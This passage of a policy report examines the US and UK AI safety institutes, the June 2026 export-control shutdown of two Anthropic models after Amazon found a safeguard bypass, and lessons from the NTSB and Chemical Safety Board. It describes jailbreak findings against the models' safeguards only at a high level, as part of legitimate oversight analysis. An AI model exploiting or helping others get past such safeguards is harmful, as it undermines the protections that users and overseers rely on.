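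Whichever account is right, the episode may make recruitment harder. Most people who know frontier models well have worked for one of the few companies that build them, so candidates now have to consider whether the administration is on good terms with their former employer.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The April statement that Mitchell quoted had called Fall the center's next director and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST only at the end of June, also became the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent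 successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time for the center and probably less standing to resist instructions from above.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had taken down a web page about the center's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without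 explanation.

Members of both parties objected. In June the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify both directors' departures and the block on publication by September 1. Such letters create publicity, but neither a single senator nor a committee's senior minority member can force an agency to publish.

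The Associated Press's claim in November that the center had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, and the joint report on Kimi K3 came out six days later. The center also still issues guidance, including a draft on how to measure the help a model gives its users, which is open for comment until February 2027. But both July evaluations were of Chinese models, and in early December the one on Kimi K3 was still the latest model evaluation in NIST's list of AI news. Khanna complained that even the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

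The instruction was supposedly a pause. The White House finished the order's testing framework in August, which weakened the original reason for the pause, but the center has not visibly resumed publishing on American models.

### What an institute loses when it cannot publish

When an institute warns developers and ministers privately, its findings reach only people who may have their own reasons to let a launch go ahead. Publishing the findings informs others who might act on them, such as hospitals choosing a model, security teams deciding what to repair first, and legislators judging whether the law is strong enough. Publication also makes private warnings more effective, because a developer has more reason to fix a flaw it expects to become public.

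Published reports also let outsiders check the government and the institute itself. The public cannot object to a minister's failure to act on a bad result unless it knows about the result, and other researchers need to read how the testers ran a test to find mistakes in it.

When an institute doesn't publish regularly, outsiders can't tell whether its silence means that it never tested a model, found nothing wrong, or found something alarming and could not say so. Developers can still disclose an institute's findings in their system cards, but they choose what to include. Transformer notes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Readers can't tell whether CAISI found nothing or the companies left its findings out.

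Publishing only some test results can be more misleading than publishing none. Suppose an institute finds serious flaws in three of ten American models and five of ten Chinese ones, but is allowed to publish only the Chinese results. A buyer sees five warnings about Chinese models and none about American ones. The buyer might then choose one of the three flawed American models, believing that government testers had cleared it.

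### The security case for secrecy

The officials who ordered the pause worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, according to the Journal. A detailed evaluation could show an attacker which requests get past a model's safeguards. Budd, who wanted the reports published, accepted that foreign governments might try to steal American technology or tamper with models.

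These dangers justify leaving out details or delaying a report until the developer has repaired a flaw, but they don't justify withholding every result. For the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The report's text gives that figure without naming those models or explaining how to repeat the attacks. Readers can therefore see how dangerous the best models have become from a report that contains very little an attacker could use.

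Kimi K3 was a safer subject for a public report because it was weaker and its developer was about to publish the weights. An evaluation of an unreleased American model would need more caution. UK AISI named both OpenAI models in its Zero Energy report, but they were already on sale.

Ending the pause might not restore much. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when the government may share its classified assessments with developers and researchers. The center's NIST page now says it leads "unclassified" evaluations. If the most worrying tests move to the NSA, the center will have less to publish, even if officials let it publish everything it has.

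### Closer to the president

In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters reported that a White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center formally remains part of Commerce.

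Supporters of the move can point to what happened in June, when the center was further from decision-makers. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved. The center seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but the decision came out of a contest between cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders. Testers who work beside the people making such decisions have a better chance of being heard. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* made a similar argument for Britain's new AI Taskforce in July 2026, citing the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce as proof of what a unit that answers directly to the prime minister can achieve.

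The critics the Associated Press interviewed fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Their fear has some basis. Cairncross took part in stopping the publications in June, and his office asked companies in September to keep new models from UK AISI. If the reported plan goes ahead, testers will answer to him. They may have more influence on decisions inside the government while the public learns less about what they found.

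This kind of influence also depends on who holds which job, so a center that relies on one powerful patron can lose its influence as quickly as the patron does. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two architects of the administration's AI policy, were stepping back or leaving. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross were meanwhile disputing who should lead the response to new models. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

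Supporters also hope that a place near the president will bring more money. There is little evidence for this so far, because the administration asked Congress for a large increase before it decided to move anyone.

### Money and staff

The Associated Press puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The loan ran only until that fiscal year ended in September.

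| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for the US center, fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | Funding for the center in a House bill, mid-2026 |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of the cost of the center's tasks under the AI Action Plan |
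| $80–90 million | UK AISI's budget, as press comparisons imply |

The last row is a calculation from two ratios, not an official figure. One report puts the British institute's funding at eight times the American center's $10 million, or $80 million. Transformer puts it at almost six times $15 million, or just under $90 million. The two reports therefore roughly agree about the British budget and differ mainly over whether to count the loan.

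Transformer also says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but gives neither headcount. IFP assumes a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, but a team of that size has to choose which models to test closely. When several developers launch models in the same week, as happened in September 2026, some models will probably get only a brief look.

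A government can weaken an institute through its budget without openly opposing it. IFP describes the appropriation as "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no minimum. The department could also provide more, since NIST's leaders can redirect much of a research account of about $1.1 billion. Some members of Congress wanted to give the center more than the House bill's $20 million, but a procedural rule barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would also give the center a statutory basis.

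### What British ministers can change alone

UK AISI has more money and publishes more freely than its American counterpart, but it has no statutory basis either. Ministers have changed its name and its place in government by announcement.

When the institute took its present name in February 2025, the minister said that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not center on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The statement narrowed the institute's public remit, although the minister presented it as a better description of what the team had always done. The narrower remit would make it easier to rule out a later study of, say, discrimination by a widely used model.

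The change in July 2026 went further because the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the institute's host, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their voluntary commitments to that department, which no longer exists. Responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported that a minister announced the reorganization in a written statement, on which Parliament does not vote.

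| Change to UK AISI | Does Parliament have to approve it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New name or narrower remit | No | February 2025 |
| New home in government | No | July 2026 |
| An end to published results | No | None in the UK; compare CAISI in June 2026 |
| A smaller share of its host's budget | No | None on record |
| Closure | No | None |
| More money for its host as a whole | Yes, in the annual votes on spending | Every year |
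| A legal power to demand or block models | Yes, by statute | None |

Ministers have less freedom over the institute's staff, who are civil servants. The law generally requires the government to appoint civil servants on merit, so a minister could not easily repeat what happened to Burns. Members of Parliament can also question ministers and hold inquiries, but they cannot reverse a decision that way.

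The institute now shares an office with the AI Taskforce, whose purpose is to spread the use of AI and increase growth. A report that frightened customers away from a major developer would be awkward for the Taskforce, as it might be for the US Commerce Department, which exists to promote business. So far the reorganization has not silenced the institute, which has since published its unfavorable results on GPT-6 Astra in September and its Zero Energy results in December. But those reports appeared because ministers allowed them. UK AISI has no legal guarantee of independence, unlike some older agencies that can only make recommendations.

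## What happens when a government wants to stop a model its institute cannot stop?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, although its testing center had no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The evidence came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and no one has publicly reported that an institute's test prompted the order.

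### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was on general sale and redirected requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked these cyber safeguards and was available only to vetted defenders of important software. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

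Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on how this came about. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought it up on a call scheduled for another subject. In Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a source says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

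On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff met to discuss the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at about 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on three calls that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

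Talks in Washington stalled the following week. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

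By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised government testers expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power. These promises go further than the published terms of the earlier access agreements, though Anthropic did not describe them as a condition of getting its models back.

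### The evidence, and who had tested the model

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. Cai and Haslett report that White House officials had asked the NSA to look at Amazon's findings and thought they had proof.

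Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that it had received only verbal evidence and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

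On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. It named the models it compared, and the government has published nothing that contradicts the comparison. But officials may have feared that the bypass could be broadened. Fable 5 had the same hacking ability as Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards, so a broader bypass would have exposed far more than Amazon's demonstration did.

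Officials also had another reason to act. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays a Washington Post account that the dispute began when Anthropic showed the administration a list of 111 organizations that were to receive an earlier Mythos model, then disclosed that about 50 others already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

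Anthropic says officials did not mention Chinese access during the talks about the bypass. Still, concern about Chinese access explains two features of the order that the bypass does not. The order covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass, and it applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could also have used Amazon's technique.

UK AISI and the US government had both taken part in attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that UK AISI had "made progress" toward a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing. A universal jailbreak lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway, and no account connects UK AISI's result with the order three days later.

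CAISI's role was clearest after the shutdown. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that other officials had just treated as a national security problem. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of this, because shortly before the order officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports.

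### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this directive unprecedented.

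Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. In it, Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the regulation an odd choice, because Lutnick restricted access for foreign nationals of every country and named no military-intelligence use.

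It is harder to say what Anthropic was exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But Fable 5's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers when customers used it, so a control on weights would have affected only some of the company's foreign staff. Answers could count as exports if they contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weak basis for cutting off a user who wants help with a spreadsheet.

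The government therefore needed to treat access to the model as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. According to the Harvard essay, answering a prompt probably does not release the model's technology, since the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

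The government's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But software companies face a similar risk. Engineers can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

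Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. The Harvard essay, published afterward, calls the letter's legal backing novel and uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

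Even if the order was lawful, the procedure gave Anthropic little protection. The company had hours to respond, the letter did not explain the danger, and no published standard defined a sufficient repair. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most of the usual rules on public notice and judicial review. A company can still argue in court that an order exceeds the law or violates the Constitution, but the case could easily last longer than the model's commercial life.

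Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop releases. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. On June 12, the company complained that the government had acted without a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

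On June 26, the day Commerce eased its restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release. The government had therefore held back a major product for at least 12 days without issuing an order, and neither side published a test result that explained the delay.

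OpenAI might have agreed even without Anthropic's example, since Executive Order 14409 had already proposed that trusted partners receive new models first. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's newest product in an afternoon. A person familiar with the June 12 order told Axios that companies would not defy the White House after that.

### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner argued in August, for the Center for American Progress, that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He returned to the argument in Lawfare in October. He says the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. In his view, the export controls serve as a threat behind each "voluntary" request. In October he was still asking which models the unpublished framework covered and who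 could read it.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He objects to leaving that power with a president who can use it secretly. A president could, for instance, delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which his family had invested. The R Street Institute reaches a similar conclusion through a more free-market argument. It calls the order the mandatory preclearance that the June executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework.

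There are good reasons to resist the label. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a license, and Commerce intervened only afterwards. The order named two models from one company, and it lapsed without leaving anyone under a general duty. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request it received. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) uses a looser phrase, "ad hoc government control".

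That phrase fits the evidence better. For 18 days Anthropic did need a license to serve foreigners, but a licensing system would also tell developers what to submit and what standard to meet, and give them a right to sell once they had met it. Developers in 2026 had none of those assurances. But Conner is right about the pressure they face, and an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. If officials apply that rule consistently, the difference between ad hoc control and licensing will matter less to a developer planning a launch.

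### Findings and actions with no rule between them

In June, the government had a strong control action and several organizations were observing the model, but no rule in the control loop specified which findings should lead to which action. The table compares four cases.

| Case | Source of the finding | Known US government response |
|---|---|---|
| Progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, before launch | UK AISI | None |
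| Narrow bypass of Fable 5, June 11 | Amazon | Export controls the next day |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | No finding published | Request to limit the launch |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra defeat UK AISI's hardest cyber range, December 1 | UK AISI | None |

The Fable 5 results came at most weeks apart. A complete universal jailbreak would have been much more dangerous than Amazon's bypass, but officials acted only on the bypass. They may have had sound reasons, since UK AISI had made only partial progress toward a universal jailbreak. Nothing required them to give those reasons, or even to consider the institute's result.

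A government is likely to make the mistake of stopping a model over a minor flaw. Nearly every model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, so a government that acted on any jailbreak would in practice stop whichever models had flaws that a cabinet member happened to hear about. Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and no obvious wish to hurt it, but the next report might come from a competitor. Developers may also become more reluctant to let outsiders look for flaws if a government can shut down a product over one report.

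Anthropic has proposed a way to judge such reports and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability and range of attacks. It might score high on ease of discovery, because it essentially involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. The proposal does not yet include a score at which a government should act.

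The opposite error is to let a dangerous model through, which could happen if a serious finding reaches only technical staff or concerns a developer the White House does not want to upset. Export law also does not stop Americans from misusing a model at home, and it generally exempts software that is already published, which makes it a poor tool against open-weight models.

The order could also have failed in its purpose while harming people who were trying to reduce the risk. It cut off foreign security teams that were using Mythos to repair their own systems, and it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models whose safeguards the government wanted fixed. Lutnick's terms would have left American users free to exploit the bypass. Those users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,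 Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the same order and keep selling the model to Americans.

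## How do accident investigators that can only recommend get results?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) are US agencies that investigate accidents and recommend changes but cannot order anyone to make them. Recipients still carry out most of the recommendations, partly because both boards can by law compel evidence and publish without another agency's permission, and certain senior officials must answer their recommendations in writing by a fixed date. AI safety institutes have none of these legal advantages. Even with these advantages, the boards have waited decades for some of the most expensive changes.

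### Two boards outside the regulators

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railroads, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation and made it a separate agency in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that the department regulates transportation, so an accident may expose failings in the department's own work.

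In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, because four bolts were missing. The NTSB finished its investigation in June 2025. It blamed Boeing, but it also found that the Department of Transportation's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had contributed by supervising Boeing poorly. A board that reported to the head of that department might have found it harder to criticize the FAA.

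The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) does similar work for chemical plants and refineries. Congress created it in 1990, and it opened in 1998. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly check whether a company broke a rule. The CSB looks for root causes, including some that no rule covers, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance, a former OSHA official explained in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. The CSB is small. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 42 full-time staff and a budget of $14.4 million, about as much as the American AI testing center had in 2026.

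### The powers behind the advice

The Chemical Safety Board's founding law, reproduced in its *Legislative Authority*, lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents and order chemical companies to answer written questions. After a release that kills or seriously injures someone, or causes substantial damage, its investigators may enter the site, take samples and inspect records. If a company refuses a request for information, the board's chair or the head of the EPA can enforce it. The NTSB has similar powers to subpoena evidence and inspect records.

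The same law protects the CSB's independence. No other agency may demand to approve a report before it goes to Congress, and no court may review one. When the board sends the White House a budget request, it must also send Congress a copy, so lawmakers can see what it asked for before officials cut it. The president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board used this freedom early in 2026, when it warned that the administration's plan to loosen the rules on chemical accidents would be "a significant step backwards".

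The CSB must publicly report the facts and probable cause of each accident it investigates. Companies can ask it to keep trade secrets confidential, but they must show that disclosure would probably do them substantial competitive harm. The board may not withhold anything from Congress on that ground. The law also bars anyone from using the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to be guarded with investigators.

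The duty to respond is the part of the design most relevant to bodies that can only advise. *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to tell the NTSB in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part, or not at all. The Secretary must include a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB must publish the recommendation and the response in a free online database. The Secretary must also report to Congress each year on recommendations about airlines and explain any timetable dates the department has missed.

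The CSB's law sets a longer deadline of 180 days for the head of the EPA and the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA. They too must give reasons if they reject a recommendation or adopt only part of it.

Neither deadline applies to companies. The NTSB has sent recommendations to more than 2,470 recipients, including manufacturers, railroads and state governments, and it can only ask most of them to reply. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* requests an answer within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. Neither statute sets a penalty for officials who answer late. In the early 2000s the CSB asked OSHA for tighter rules on chemicals that can react violently. OSHA had not replied 195 days later, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline*.

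The boards therefore also rely on persistence. In 2025, NTSB staff met with recipients 62 times about recommendations and followed up 138 times by phone or email. Board members and staff also testified to state legislatures or helped them with bills 19 times.

### How many recommendations do recipients accept?

The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a 90% success rate. "Acceptable" covers recipients who did what the board asked, met the same aim in another way, or did more than it asked.

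These rates depend heavily on which recommendations the board leaves out. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Statistics* shows that, as of January 2017, the CSB had issued 788 recommendations and closed 599. Recipients had satisfied the board on 523 of the closed recommendations and failed to on 23. The other 53 no longer applied, or the board had reconsidered or replaced them.

| Recommendations counted | Number | Share that satisfied the board |
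|---|---|---|
| All issued | 788 | 66% |
| All closed | 599 | 87% |
| Closed as acceptable or unacceptable only | 546 | 96% |

The NTSB's 90% for 2025 uses the most favorable of these methods. The CSB's latest headline figure, 88%, is also easy to misread, because it is the share of recommendations the board has closed for any reason, including refusals. The NTSB's own reports are inconsistent about what the 82% measures. The *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* gives it as a share of all the recommendations the agency has ever issued, but if 82% of the roughly 13,000 closed recommendations succeeded, the share of all 15,700 would be only about 68%.

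A board can also keep its success rate high by leaving a refused recommendation open. At the end of 2025, 197 NTSB recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies were open with an unacceptable response, more than five times the number those bodies had completed acceptably that year. The NTSB has a good reason to keep them open, since it still hopes to change the recipients' minds, but a reader who sees only the success rate will not know about these refusals.

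Outside analysts have found a weaker record with the aviation regulator. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reports that over about 25 years, the NTSB either closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA after judging the agency's response unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash.

### Quick repairs and slow ones

Small changes can happen fast. In May 2026 the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its report on a fatal explosion at a food-coloring plant in Kentucky, and asked a molasses company and a trade association to get warnings added to safety data sheets. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* shows that it had closed both recommendations as acceptable by the fall. The same page lists a request from March 2003 to change a model fire code, which is still open. The CSB classes the response as acceptable because the organization that writes the code plans to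 act. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2012), which also audits the CSB, examined what was delaying adoption of the board's recommendations.

Some organizations act before the NTSB has recommended anything. The NTSB counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after a light rail vehicle ran into the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, the transit agency worked with investigators and cut the speed limit on the approach from 15 to 5 miles per hour. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic made repairs after hearing from CAISI and UK AISI. In such cases, an operator that learns of a flaw doesn't need an order to fix it, because the repair costs little compared with another accident.

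Getting train control adopted was much harder. The equipment automatically slows or stops a train if the engineer misses a signal or drives too fast. The NTSB began urging it in about 1970, after two passenger trains collided in Connecticut, but it was expensive and the railroads resisted it for decades. In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month Congress required the technology on major routes by 2015. It later extended the deadline, and the railroads finished in December 2020.

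The NTSB had pressed for train control for about 38 years before the law required it. Its persistence mattered, because a well-argued remedy was ready when the crash made Congress willing to act. But it took both the crash and a statute to make the railroads install the equipment, and the system wasn't finished until 12 years after the law passed.

The CSB's clearest failure concerns combustible dust. Fine particles of sugar, flour, wood or metal can explode when they hang in the air near a flame or spark. In November 2006 the CSB recommended that OSHA adopt a national standard for controlling the hazard. Fifteen months later sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017. Twenty years after the recommendation, the United States still has no general federal standard.

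OSHA had the power to write the rule, but the CSB could not make it finish, even with evidence and the right to a written answer. The CSB has had more success with individual companies. After a 2017 explosion at a Wisconsin corn mill, it asked the owner to have outside experts analyze the mill's dust hazards and to install the protective equipment they identified. It has since judged the response acceptable and closed the recommendation. One mill's compliance counts as much in the statistics as a national standard would, so acceptance rates can be high even when the most important recommendation is not carried out.

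### The attempts to close the CSB

On May 26, 2026, a tank of caustic chemicals ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) sent a team to investigate while the president's budget proposed to abolish the board. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) reported that this was President Trump's sixth attempt to defund the CSB since 2017. House Republicans separately proposed keeping it open but cutting its funding by more than 40%.

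The White House budget office told Sherwood that the CSB duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA, and that its independence from the president is unconstitutional. In an earlier budget request, for fiscal 2026, the White House complained that the board recommends policies it has "no authority to create or enforce", according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*. That complaint treats the board's lack of power as a reason to close it, and opponents of an AI institute could make the same argument.

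Congress instead kept the CSB's funding at about $14 million that time, as NSPE (2026), an engineers' society, reported. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association for the industry the board investigates, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. In September 2026 the CSB was still publishing investigation reports.

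A president can also weaken the board without abolishing it by leaving seats empty, because no statute can make a president fill them. Three of the five seats are empty now, and President Biden nominated both remaining members. The members must approve each investigation report, so the CSB could stop producing reports if both left and nobody replaced them. Its statute still gives it much better protection than UK AISI or the American center has, because a president needs Congress to close it.

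### Compared with an AI institute

The table compares the two boards with the British and American AI institutes.

| Feature | NTSB | CSB | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After accidents | After accidents; it may also study hazards in advance | Mostly before or soon after a release |
| Evidence | Compulsory | Compulsory | What developers agree to provide, plus published models |
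| Place in government | Separate agency | Separate agency | Unit inside a department or ministry |
| Reports | Must publish | Must publish | Publishes if its superiors allow it |
| Main regulators it advises | FAA and other transportation regulators | EPA and OSHA | None with a general power over releases |
| Official duty to answer | 90 days | 180 days | None |

Unlike accident investigators, the institutes can find a danger before it hurts anyone, but this also makes their advice easier to dismiss. A developer can reasonably say that a simulated company network had no defenders, or that a model misbehaved only because the scenario was artificial, whereas nobody can argue that a crash investigated by the NTSB was unrealistic. Legislators also tend to act after disasters, as they did after Chatsworth, and an institute that does its job well may never have a disaster to cite.

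The boards' recommendations also reach officials who can impose them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations on helicopter routes 37 days later. It could not close a route itself, just as UK AISI cannot stop a launch, but the Secretary of Transportation had that power, agreed with the recommendations and acted on them at once.

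After the same crash, changes that depended on Congress moved more slowly. The NTSB's final report contained 50 recommendations, and its chair was still pressing for all of them six months later (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). One would require aircraft to carry equipment that, according to simulations, could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reported that the House and Senate still had competing bills in late July.

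### Deadlines for a faster industry

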